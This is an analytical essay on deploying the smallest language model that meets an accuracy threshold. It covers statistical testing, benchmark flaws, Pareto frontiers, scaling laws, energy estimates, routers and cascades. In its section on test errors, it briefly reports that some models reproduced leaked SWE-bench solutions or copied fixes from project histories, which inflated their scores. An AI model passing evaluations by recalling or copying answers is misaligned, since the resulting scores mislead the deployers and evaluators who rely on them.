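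A small model can have moderate overall accuracy and still fail every question in one group. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, with about 1 and 2 billion parameters, on yes-or-no reading questions. Both answered "True" to every question, so they scored 62.2 per cent overall, the share of questions for which "True" was correct, and zero on the rest. Larger systems can also perform very differently across groups. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was right on all three attempts for 15 of 48 tasks in a group labelled "go", but for none of the 18 in a group labelled "divert".

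Severe errors need a standard of their own because an average counts a misplaced newsletter and a deleted database as one error each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the typical pattern for agents: most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score safety as

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

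with severity running from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. This helps, but an agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks and one that commits a grave violation in 1 per cent both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues see the danger of averaging, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint.

A deployer can do the same with all four standards and choose the smallest model that meets every one. Siraj and Barbati connect this to the ε-constraint method, an established technique in decision analysis that turns all objectives but one into minimum requirements. The rule therefore works even if one number can't describe a task. However, fewer small models will qualify, and the deployer needs separate evidence for each requirement.

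### Where the threshold comes from

The deployer usually sets τ, from one of three starting points: how well people do the task, how well the existing system does it, or what an error costs. A little algebra connects them. Let h be the accuracy of the staff who now sort the emails, p the accuracy of the model, L the cost of a wrongly sorted email, and c_h and c_m the costs of having a person or the model sort one. The model is the better choice if

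(1 − p)·L + c_m < (1 − h)·L + c_h

which rearranges to

p > h − (c_h − c_m) / L

The threshold, τ, is therefore the human baseline accuracy minus the ratio of the saving per email to the cost of an error. If the staff are 96 per cent accurate and the model saves $0.50 an email, τ is 91 per cent when an error costs $10 and 95.5 per cent when an error costs $100. The same formula works when the model replaces older software, using that software's accuracy and cost instead of the staff's.

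L is the hardest quantity to set. A company that counts only its own losses will set it too low if customers bear most of the harm, and a single L makes no sense if a few errors are far worse than the rest. Engineers in other fields start from the worst outcome. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which an airline could not derive from the average accuracy of its instruments.

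The formula also shows that extra accuracy above τ can be valuable, although the rule treats it as worthless. If every error costs $10, one more percentage point saves $0.10 an email, whether the model starts at 90 or 95 per cent. Processing a 1,000-token email costs $0.004 at $4 per million tokens, which Citi gave as the average price of top models, so the company would gain by buying a more accurate model than the threshold requires. A threshold fully describes the need only where the payoff changes at that level, as when a contract imposes a penalty below 90 per cent and offers no reward above it.

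### Whether a model has passed

Suppose the threshold τ is 90 per cent and a model sorts 184 of 200 test emails correctly. Its score is 92 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 87 to 95 per cent, so the test has not shown that the model meets the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would sort 184 or more correctly about one time in five.

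The company can avoid this by requiring the lower end of the interval, rather than the score itself, to reach τ. For a one-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of error, the model then has to sort at least 188 of the 200 emails correctly, or 94 per cent. This rule makes the company less likely to accept a bad model but more likely to reject a good one. A model whose true accuracy is 93 per cent would pass only about 35 per cent of the time. With 1,000 emails, the required score falls to about 91.6 per cent, or 916 correct answers, and the same model passes about 96 per cent of the time. A company that applies this rule to a short test therefore tends to choose a bigger model than it needs.

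Running the model five times on each of 200 emails provides less information than running it once on each of 1,000 emails, because the five results for an email resemble each other. Wan and colleagues ran each model 55 times on their longest jobs, but those runs used data and services from only 11 simulated companies. They calculated that treating the runs as independent would have made their intervals about half as wide as they should be.

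Rare errors require much larger tests. If severe errors happen at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives r ≈ 3/n, so after 300 trials without a severe error, the rate could still be about 1 per cent. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a severe error, and by the same arithmetic the aviation target would take three billion flight hours. The company can run fewer trials by testing only the kinds of email that can lead to a severe error. If these are all reports of stolen cards, which make up 2 per cent of emails, 300 such reports without a severe error are enough to show a rate below about 1 per cent of the reports, or one in 5,000 of all emails.

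When a smaller model would replace an existing one, the company can compare them on the same emails. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The method ignores items that both models get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of items that only the old model gets right and c the number that only the new one gets right. If the two models are equally accurate, b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Comparing the models item by item removes much of the noise. Two of the three versions of the test tried in the paper detected a drop of 0.3 percentage points in the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 questions.

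A test for deterioration can't show that the new model is nearly as good as the old one. Suppose the old model sorts 920 of 1,000 emails correctly and the new one 910, with b = 50 and c = 40. A fair coin gives 50 or more heads in 90 tosses about 17 per cent of the time, so there is no convincing evidence that the new model is worse, but it could still be worse by more than the company would accept. To check this, the company needs a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to compare a cheaper or gentler treatment with the standard one. The company first decides how large a loss it would accept, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. Here the estimated loss is 1 point, with an upper bound of about 2.6 points, so the new model passes if the company would accept a loss of 3 points but not if it would accept only 2.

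The difference matters when advocates of cheaper models report almost no loss in quality. Siraj and Barbati describe a system by Nowak (2026) that sends each of 500 business prompts to a cheaper or a stronger model. It cost 37.4 per cent less than always using the stronger model and gave a sufficient response to 94.4 per cent of the prompts instead of 94.6 per cent, a difference of one prompt. A reader can't tell how large the true loss might be without knowing for how many prompts the two approaches had different results.

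### Choosing among many candidates

Google's procedure of testing models from the smallest upwards can select a model that passes by luck, and that risk is large with a test of 200 emails. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 88 per cent, each has about a 23 per cent chance of scoring 90 per cent or more. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. Real models share training data and get some of the same emails wrong, which lowers the chance of a false pass, but not below the 23 per cent for a single model.

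Luck in test scores is a bigger problem when choosing the smallest sufficient model than when choosing the best one. The model with the highest score is often well above the threshold, so a little luck does no harm. A search for the smallest model that passes tends to select models near the threshold, and the smallest models are also the most likely to be below it.

Requiring 188 correct answers lowers the chance of a false pass in this example from 92 to about 3.5 per cent. It protects less well against models just short of 90 per cent, since ten of those could still produce a false pass about 28 per cent of the time. The company could raise the threshold again, to 191, to allow for ten candidates, but retesting only the chosen model on a fresh set is cleaner. The first test can then be as lenient as the company likes, because luck on it doesn't carry over to the second. If the model fails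 the retest, the company needs another fresh set for the next candidate, because reusing the second set would give more models a chance to pass by luck.

Public rankings rarely separate the models near the top. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on work for the German public sector and calculated confidence intervals for the scores. In question answering, the top model's interval overlapped with those of 15 others, and only 2 of the 38 neighbouring pairs in the ranking had intervals that didn't overlap. But in summarising documents, the top model was clearly ahead.

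Dalerci and colleagues suggest that an office can choose among the 16 leading models for question answering by energy use or transparency without giving up quality. This is close to the smallest-sufficient rule, but it goes a little beyond the evidence. The models' overlapping intervals mean that the test couldn't distinguish between them, but they may still differ in quality. Comparing them on the same questions, as Kübler and colleagues recommend, might reveal differences between some of them.

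### The same score with different answers

Developers often justify a compressed model by showing that it scores as well as the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared original and compressed models answer by answer. In the main comparison, six quantisation methods changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points on seven benchmarks, yet up to 13.6 per cent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

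The flips largely cancel out because compression is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Compression slightly disturbs the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and this changes the answer only if the top two are close together. They are usually closer when the model is wrong. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model stored at 4 bits, 5 per cent of the right answers changed, compared with 13 per cent of the wrong ones. There are more ways to be wrong than right, so only some of the changed wrong answers become right, but enough do to offset much of the loss. Larger models generally had fewer flips, and easy tasks produced fewer than hard ones.

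Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the job, but they worry about jobs that differ from it. In open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4, the compressed models with many flips did noticeably worse than the originals, even though their benchmark scores had barely changed.

Kübler and colleagues dispute that flips are a good sign of damage. When they ran the same 8-billion-parameter model twice with identical settings, 1.3 per cent of its results flipped, and changes of hardware or software that should have made no difference flipped up to 2.8 per cent. The cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Two compressed versions had almost the same share of flips, 8.7 and 9.0 per cent, but only the second had lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues recommend a proper test of accuracy instead, and point out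 that a drop of up to 2 points, which Dutta and colleagues called negligible, can be clear evidence of a worse model.

If a deployer cares only whether a model reaches τ, Kübler and colleagues have the better argument, because flips that cancel out don't change p(m). But flips matter to a company that has adapted to the old model's mistakes, such as by having staff check the kinds of email that model got wrong. They also matter if the new errors fall mostly on one group of customers, which the overall score would not show.

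Later work supports the basic observation. Qamar and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks at six levels of precision. On a test of physical common sense, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 77.3 per cent at full precision and 77.2 per cent at 4 bits, but 4.1 per cent of its answers flipped. A different 4-bit method, which keeps the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision, scored 77.1 per cent with 2.7 per cent flipped. A company comparing the two 4-bit methods on accuracy and memory would have seen almost no difference. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, also found that behaviour changed when accuracy did not, but the two groups share most of their members, so this isn't independent confirmation.

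### Errors in the test itself

All of this assumes that the test marks answers correctly, and even a widely used benchmark can fail to do so. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model has to change a program to fix a described fault, and it succeeds if the changed program passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

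Most of the flaws made scores too low. In one problem, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In others, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed in such ways. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent, so a company that required 90 per cent on this benchmark would reject it.

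Leaked solutions had the opposite effect. The problems and their fixes are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling a parameter name from the project's later release notes. A threshold above 84 per cent would therefore favour models that had seen the answers. Li found that larger models recall more rare facts, so they may benefit more from such leaks.

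OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1 per cent). Again, some tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found tests this weak in 9.4 per cent of tasks.

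The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on this benchmark, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, at most 531 were sound, so at least 56 of those successes came from broken tasks. Some may reflect sensible guesses about what an unclear description meant, but others probably don't. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an earlier audit by an outsider that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

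A high threshold on a flawed benchmark can exclude a capable small model and admit one that has memorised the answers. The company with the emails is in a better position than these benchmark designers, because its emails are private and its staff can check the disputed ones. They should do this before the company concludes that a model has failed, since some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the company's own answer key. Even with correct marking, a test can understate a model's ability if the tester used the model badly.

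### When the work changes

A model can pass a sound test and still fall short in use because the work differs from the test. Dalerci and colleagues give an example from public administration, where many German-language benchmarks are translations of American ones. A translated question about the American system of government is still irrelevant to a German civil servant.

Smaller differences can matter as well. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by changing the conditions without changing the task, then dividing the new accuracy by the old. They might rephrase "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan", or reorder the fields of a database. A model with 92 per cent accuracy and a ratio of 0.95 drops to about 87 per cent under the new conditions. A company that tests a model only on tidy, uniformly worded requests should therefore expect lower accuracy in use.

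The mix of work can also change while the individual items stay the same. The model in the first example sorted 94 per cent of English emails and 74 per cent of Polish ones correctly, which gave 92 per cent overall when a tenth of the emails were Polish. If the company expands in Poland and the Polish share rises to 30 per cent, average accuracy falls to 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 74 = 88 per cent, and the same model is no longer sufficient. A threshold for the worst group would have prevented this, because no mix of English and Polish emails can bring the average below the lower of the two scores. The threshold gives no protection if customers start writing in Ukrainian and the test contained no Ukrainian emails.

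## The trade-off between error and size

Making fewer errors usually takes a bigger model, so a deployer has to weigh error against size. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about size and error has no reason to choose a dominated model, such as one that is larger than its rival and makes more errors. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Switching from one model on the frontier to another to reduce either error or size always increases the other.

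### One point on the frontier

Dalerci and colleagues calculated a frontier for the 39 models in their MÖVE benchmark, which covers summarising documents, answering questions and extracting topics. The table gives the estimated energy per query and average score for seven of them.

| Model | Energy per query (Wh) | Average score | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken 7B | 0.647 | 0.476 | None |
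| Gemma2 2B | 0.701 | 0.625 | None |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.773 | 0.696 | None |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.809 | 0.627 | Gemma2 9B |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.996 | 0.666 | Gemma2 9B |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.128 | 0.699 | None |
| Smollm 1.7B | 1.224 | 0.426 | All six others |

Smollm has the fewest parameters of the seven models but uses the most energy, probably because its outputs are so long. In question answering, they were 52 times as long as the reference answers. If size were measured by parameters instead of energy, Gemma3 4B would join the frontier, because it is smaller than Gemma2 9B and scores higher than Gemma2 2B.

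The smallest-sufficient rule turns error into a constraint and picks one point on the frontier. With energy as s(m), it selects Gemma2 2B when τ is 0.60, Gemma2 9B when τ is 0.65 and GPT-4o Mini when τ is 0.698. The rule can select a dominated model only if that model ties on energy with the one that dominates it. The dominating model scores at least as well, so it passes whenever the dominated one does, and if it uses less energy, the rule picks it over the dominated one. If the two use the same energy, the deployer should take the one with the higher score.

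Conversely, the rule selects each model on the frontier for some value of τ, such as that model's own score. Setting τ therefore amounts to choosing a point on the frontier. The rule doesn't determine that choice, so it makes sense to look at the frontier first. Moving from Gemma2 2B to Gemma2 9B takes 10 per cent more energy and raises the score by 0.071. Moving on to GPT-4o Mini takes another 46 per cent and adds 0.003. An office that fixed τ at 0.62 without looking at the frontier would miss a large improvement available for little extra energy.

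### Diminishing returns to size

The frontier tends to flatten because each increase in size removes less error than the one before. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, expressed this as a formula. Their team at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the loss of the models to

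L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34. With that value, doubling the parameters multiplies the size term by 2^(−0.34) ≈ 0.79, a cut of about 21 per cent. Halving the term requires 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times as many parameters. Each further doubling cuts the term by the same percentage but by a smaller amount, and no increase in size reduces E.

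The formula was meant to divide a training budget between model size and data. Earlier advice had favoured size, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the two in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as for Gopher, which had 280 billion, but about four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, so Gopher was a dominated model.

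The original constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the lead authors of the original paper later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors of the fit instead of adding them up. The corrected formula is

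L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The exponent for data rose from 0.285 to 0.366, but the exponent for size hardly changed. With the new size exponent, doubling the parameters still cuts the size term by about 21 per cent.

According to the corrected formula, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 2.07. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data has a loss of about 1.97, which is about 5 per cent lower. Training the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens instead would lower its loss by 0.044, a slightly larger reduction than it would get from doubling in size. The developer pays for the extra training once, whereas a larger model costs more every time someone uses it. Developers therefore train small models on far more data than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025)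 explains.

These figures show the shape of the curve, but a deployer can't use them to calculate the smallest sufficient size. Fifteen trillion tokens is 30 times more than any model in the original experiments was trained on, and extrapolations of this kind are unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

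Loss also differs from error on a task. The densing law relies on an S-shaped curve relating loss to task score, and a small fall in loss can change the score a lot in the middle of the curve but hardly at all at the ends. A larger model may do much better on one job and no better on another, even though its loss falls by the same amount, so the deployer has to measure the error on the actual job.

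### How much energy smaller models could save

In *Small is Sufficient*, da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated what would happen if everyone stopped using models larger than they needed. They covered 14 tasks, including text generation, translation, speech recognition, image classification and forecasting. The tasks they selected by popularity account for 97.3 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads.

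For each task, they compared the models' utility, or benchmark score. Among the models within 5 per cent of the best score, they identified the one with the highest ratio of utility to parameters as the efficient choice. This is nearly the smallest-sufficient rule with τ at 95 per cent of the best score. Since the qualifying models differ by at most 5 per cent in utility, a model that is more than about 5 per cent smaller than another always has the higher ratio.

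On average, replacing the best model with the efficient one cut energy use by 65.8 per cent and utility by 3.9 per cent. The energy saving was 92.8 per cent in forecasting but only 18.3 per cent in image generation. Da Silva Barros and colleagues attribute such differences to how mature each task is. Researchers first build bigger models to raise the score, then look for smaller ones that can match it. In image classification, accuracy has hardly risen since 2021, and among the larger models on the frontier, extra size adds almost no accuracy.

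But many people don't use the best model. If users of small models kept them and everyone else switched to the efficient model, energy consumption would fall by an estimated 27.8 per cent overall, or 31.9 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025. The saving would range from 1 to 98 per cent depending on the task. If everyone used the best model instead, consumption would rise by 111 per cent.

Average utility rose by 4 per cent in the scenario that saved 27.8 per cent. This is possible because some popular models are both larger and worse than the efficient ones, and people keep using them out of habit or because they know the name. Replacing them accounts for part of the saving and requires no loss of quality and no threshold.

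The total is much less certain than its decimal place suggests. The researchers used downloads to estimate usage, but one person may run a downloaded model once while a company runs its copy a billion times. For closed models, they used website visits, which are a different unit. They measured the energy use of some models and estimated the rest from parameter counts, some of which were themselves estimates. The exponent on parameter count in their energy formula ranged from 0.27 to 0.84 across tasks, so a model with ten times the parameters uses 1.9 times the energy in one task and 6.9 times in another. For text generation, they measured the energy of writing a 50-token story, which is a poor guide to the energy use of models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

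The efficient models also weren't always within 5 per cent of the best. Da Silva Barros and colleagues acknowledge larger losses in four tasks, of up to 18.2 per cent. Their table shows that utility also falls by more than 5 per cent in two others, mathematical reasoning (from 22.3 to 18.2) and audio classification (from 58.3 to 55.0). Even a 5 per cent loss can be serious. If the best model is 96 per cent accurate, a model with 95 per cent of its utility is 91.2 per cent accurate and makes more than twice as many errors. The study is good evidence that many people use larger models than they need, but 27.8 per cent is a rough figure that assumes how much loss users would tolerate, and it doesn't show that the smaller models would be good enough for them.

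MÖVE compares models for one kind of organisation. Their energy use per query varied by a factor of 63, from 0.647 to 40.6 watt-hours, but their scores varied much less. In summarising, the winner, Mistral Large 3, scored 0.780 and used 27 times as much energy as GPT-4o Mini, which scored 0.770. Dalerci and colleagues count GPT-4o Mini as small, though its developer hasn't disclosed its size, and they warn that its energy figure is based on a guess.

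The 22 models with up to 20 billion parameters ranged from the best to the worst. Gemma2 9B came first of all 39 models in extracting topics, while Smollm 1.7B wrote only 39.6 per cent of its summaries in German. Large models were consistently good, so an office that can't run its own tests takes less risk by choosing one. An office that can test has a good chance of finding a small model that does almost as well, but it should test on its own documents because rankings changed even within a task. In summarisation, Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two sets of documents and 27th on a set of Swiss court decisions.

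All of MÖVE's energy figures are estimates based on model size and output length. Dalerci and colleagues compared them with measurements in 31 runs. The median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9, but in the worst case the measured consumption was nine times the estimate, because the method leaves out the energy needed to read a long document. The 63-fold range is probably the right order of magnitude, but it would be unwise to choose between two models because their estimates differ by 20 per cent.

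### The cost of ignoring performance above the threshold

A frontier can also contain two models that are close in cost but far apart in error. Suppose the company with the support emails accepts an error rate of up to 5 per cent. One model has an error rate of 4.9 per cent and costs 1 unit per email, and another has an error rate of 1 per cent and costs 1.2 units. Under the rule, the company would choose the first, because both models meet the limit and the first is cheaper.

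With L, the cost of an error, in the same units, the expected cost per email is

first model: 1 + 0.049·L
second model: 1.2 + 0.01·L

The second model is better when an error costs more than about 5 units (0.039·L > 0.2). If the first model costs $0.004 an email, the break-even point is about 2 cents per error. If each error costs $10, the total cost per email is 49 cents with the first model and about 10 cents with the second. Following the rule saves less than a tenth of a cent per email on computation but adds 39 cents in error costs.

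For any two models with costs c₁ < c₂ and error rates e₁ > e₂, the break-even cost of an error is

L* = (c₂ − c₁) / (e₁ − e₂)

The trade-off can also favour the small model. If the small model has an error rate of 10 per cent at a cost of 1 unit, and the large model has an error rate of 4 per cent at a cost of 10 units, L* is 9 / 0.06 = 150 units, or 60 cents if a unit is again $0.004. A company that can correct a misfiled newsletter for less than that should keep the small model, provided it meets the company's threshold.

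Buying the most accurate model within a fixed budget has the opposite weakness. This rule also leads to a point on the frontier, but it places no value on unspent money, so a buyer following it would choose GPT-4o Mini over Gemma2 9B for an extra 0.003 points if the budget allowed.

A small change fixes most of the problem. After finding the smallest sufficient model, the company can calculate L* for the next few models up the frontier and move up if an error costs more than L*. It needs only a rough estimate of L, enough to tell whether an error costs more or less than 2 cents. People who want to save energy can do the same calculation in watt-hours, but they have to decide how much energy a correct answer is worth. The original rule appeals partly because it lets them avoid this question, but choosing the 4.9 per cent model still implies an answer.

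### Using two models together

A deployer can also combine models, and a combination can be better than any single one. In the example that introduced the rule, a model with 8 billion parameters sorted 93 per cent of emails correctly and one with 70 billion sorted 97 per cent. With the threshold τ at 94 per cent, the rule selected the larger model. But the company could instead meet the threshold by sending only a random quarter of its emails to the larger model and the rest to the smaller one, since 0.75 × 93 + 0.25 × 97 = 94 per cent.

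Random mixing picks a model without looking at the request, so it is a natural baseline for more elaborate methods. A router tries to do better by predicting which model each request needs. A cascade runs the small model first, then passes the request to the large one if the answer looks unreliable, for example because the small model assigned it a low probability.

Take the small model with 10 per cent error at cost 1 and the large one with 4 per cent error at cost 10. Suppose a cascade escalates 30 per cent of requests, and these contain 80 per cent of the small model's errors. They are harder than average, so the large model gets 12 per cent of them wrong. The error rate is then

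0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 12% = 2% + 3.6% = 5.6%

The small model handles every request and the large model handles 30 per cent of them, so the cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. A random mix with the same cost sends a third of requests to the large model and has an error rate of 8 per cent. If the company accepts an error rate of 6 per cent, the cascade is good enough. The large model is the only single model that would also be good enough, and it costs more than twice as much as the cascade.

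The advantage depends on how well the cascade finds the errors. In this example it separates them sharply, as the small model is wrong on about 27 per cent of the escalated requests and 3 per cent of the others. If the escalated requests contained only half of the small model's errors, and the large model got 8 per cent of those requests wrong, the total error rate would be 7.4 per cent, little better than random mixing. A cascade that escalates at random does worse than a random mix, because it runs the small model even on the requests it escalates.

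Siraj and Barbati describe FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2024, as a cascade that uses a stronger model only when needed. RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues (2025), is a router that learns from people's preferences between answers. Nowak's system for business prompts is more recent and doesn't learn from past answers. Experts weight seven criteria, and the system scores each prompt on them to choose a model. It did almost as well as always using the stronger model, but how much the scoring contributed depends on how well the cheaper model does alone. If the cheaper model gave a sufficient response to 94 per cent of the prompts, choosing between the models by coin toss would have worked about as well.

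### How routers fail

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with random mixes of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 that cost the same. The researchers, from the company Fastino Labs, used 800 questions and tasks in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work. Every router did worse than the mix, by 1 to 10.5 percentage points. The gap was within the margin of error in only one setting, where the researchers had fitted the router to their own training data.

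Many of the routers chose from too many models, including dominated ones. One could choose only Claude models, and neither of the cheaper ones was on the frontier. Wang and colleagues found that two or three well-chosen models were usually enough, because models at intermediate prices added little and no model was specialised enough to be worth keeping for one kind of question. The random mix did better than the router even when they limited it to models that the router could also use. But its success depends on knowing which two models to mix, and a customer may be paying for a router because they don't know.

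Difficulty also had little effect on which model the routers chose. Most of them sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model, whether the questions were easy or hard. Some tended to send questions with long answers to cheaper models, although such questions are usually harder.

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of judging routers, by accuracy and total cost, encourages this behaviour. They use a standard model from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d). Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The gain from using a strong model instead of a weak one is

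σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

which is largest when the difficulty lies halfway between the two abilities. With abilities of 2 and 0, for example, the strong model adds 46 percentage points on a question of difficulty 1 but only 4 points on one of difficulty 5, where both models usually fail. In the experiments, escalating the second-hardest fifth of the questions gave 6.3 points more accuracy than escalating the hardest fifth. Escalating the fifth with the shortest answers gave almost the same accuracy as escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5 per cent of the price.

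Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on how much harm each error does. If all errors are equally harmful, the company should use the large model where it prevents the most errors per dollar, and it has no reason to spend money on emails that both models get wrong. If the hardest emails are the ones about stolen cards, a router that neglects them does real harm even though its average results are good. Doing worse than a random mix is a fault in either case, at least on work like that in the test.

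Wang and colleagues also built a router that does respond to difficulty, but it did no better than the random mix either. They attribute this to the good choice of models, which left little for a router to improve. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that, on questions unlike those used in training and with no weight on cost, none of the tested routers was more accurate than the best single model. A router could beat that model only by finding questions that the model gets wrong and a generally weaker one gets right, and some of those differences may be due to chance.

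Training can also make a router favour one model almost regardless of the request. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for about 79 per cent of general instructions. The routers learned to choose it nearly every time, so they were right about that often without distinguishing between requests. On a test of medical knowledge, such a router scored 39.2 per cent, while ideal choices among the same models would have scored about 83 per cent. Conversely, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, cites work by Lai and Ye that found routers chose the most expensive model more often as the budget grew, even when a cheaper one would do.

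A single score can hide which of these mistakes a router makes. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tested routers that choose between cheaper and costlier ways for models to collaborate on a problem. Some routers missed only 6 to 11 per cent of the needed escalations but escalated needlessly on 63 to 71 per cent of problems. The larger routers solved 80 to 83 per cent of the problems, compared with 56 per cent for the cheapest method, but used roughly 9 to 15 times as many tokens. Whether the extra correct answers justify the extra tokens again depends on how serious an error would be.

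Most of these tests use a broad mix of questions, so routing is harder in them than it needs to be for a company with one narrow job. The email company already knows that its model sorted 94 per cent of English emails correctly but only 74 per cent of Polish ones. Suppose a larger model costs ten times as much and sorts 94 per cent of the Polish emails correctly. If the company sends it only the Polish emails, which are a tenth of the total, the cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times that of using the small model alone. Overall accuracy rises from 92 to 94 per cent, and accuracy on Polish emails is no longer below the 90 per cent threshold. The router is a language detector, and the company can check on its own emails whether this routing beats a random mix.

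## Compute per completed task

Sorting an email takes a model one call. An agent that answers the email might look up the order, check the refund policy, call the payment system and write a reply, with a call to the model at every step. A mistake at any step can spoil the result. A small model that uses less compute per call may use more per finished task, because more of its attempts fail and the agent has to start again. The smallest-sufficient rule saves compute only if these extra attempts use less than the small model saves on its calls.

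### The crossover length

Siraj and Barbati compare models per successfully completed task. They take this approach from life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's total environmental impact, in which analysts compare delivery services per delivered parcel, not per vehicle.

Let ρ be a model's per-step reliability, the probability that it gets one step right, and let r be the energy, money or time it uses per step. In the simplest case, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one failed step spoils the whole attempt. A task of L steps then succeeds with probability ρ^L. Each attempt uses rL, and a success takes 1/ρ^L attempts on average, so the expected use per completed task is

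R = rL / ρ^L

Now compare a small model a with a larger model b that is more reliable but uses more per step. L cancels, and the small model uses less per completed task as long as

(ρ_b / ρ_a)^L < r_b / r_a

Taking logarithms gives the crossover length, beyond which the larger model uses less:

L* = ln(r_b / r_a) / ln(ρ_b / ρ_a)

In an example from Siraj and Barbati, the small model is 95 per cent reliable per step, the larger one is 99 per cent reliable, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step. The crossover length is ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.95), or about 56 steps. The table gives energy as a multiple of what the small model uses in one step.

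| Steps | Small model completes the task | Large model completes the task | Small model's energy per completed task | Large model's energy per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 1.05 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 56 | 245 |
| 56 | 6% | 57% | 990 | 983 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 16,900 | 2,730 |

At 20 steps, the small model needs 2.8 attempts per success and the larger one needs 1.2, which reduces the small model's energy advantage from tenfold to just over fourfold. At 100 steps, the small model uses about six times as much energy as the larger one.

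The crossover length is sensitive to small errors in the reliability estimate. L* falls to 44 steps if the small model is really 94 per cent reliable and rises to 75 if it is 96 per cent reliable. A test of a few hundred steps can't measure reliability to within one percentage point, so a deployer should treat the crossover as a range.

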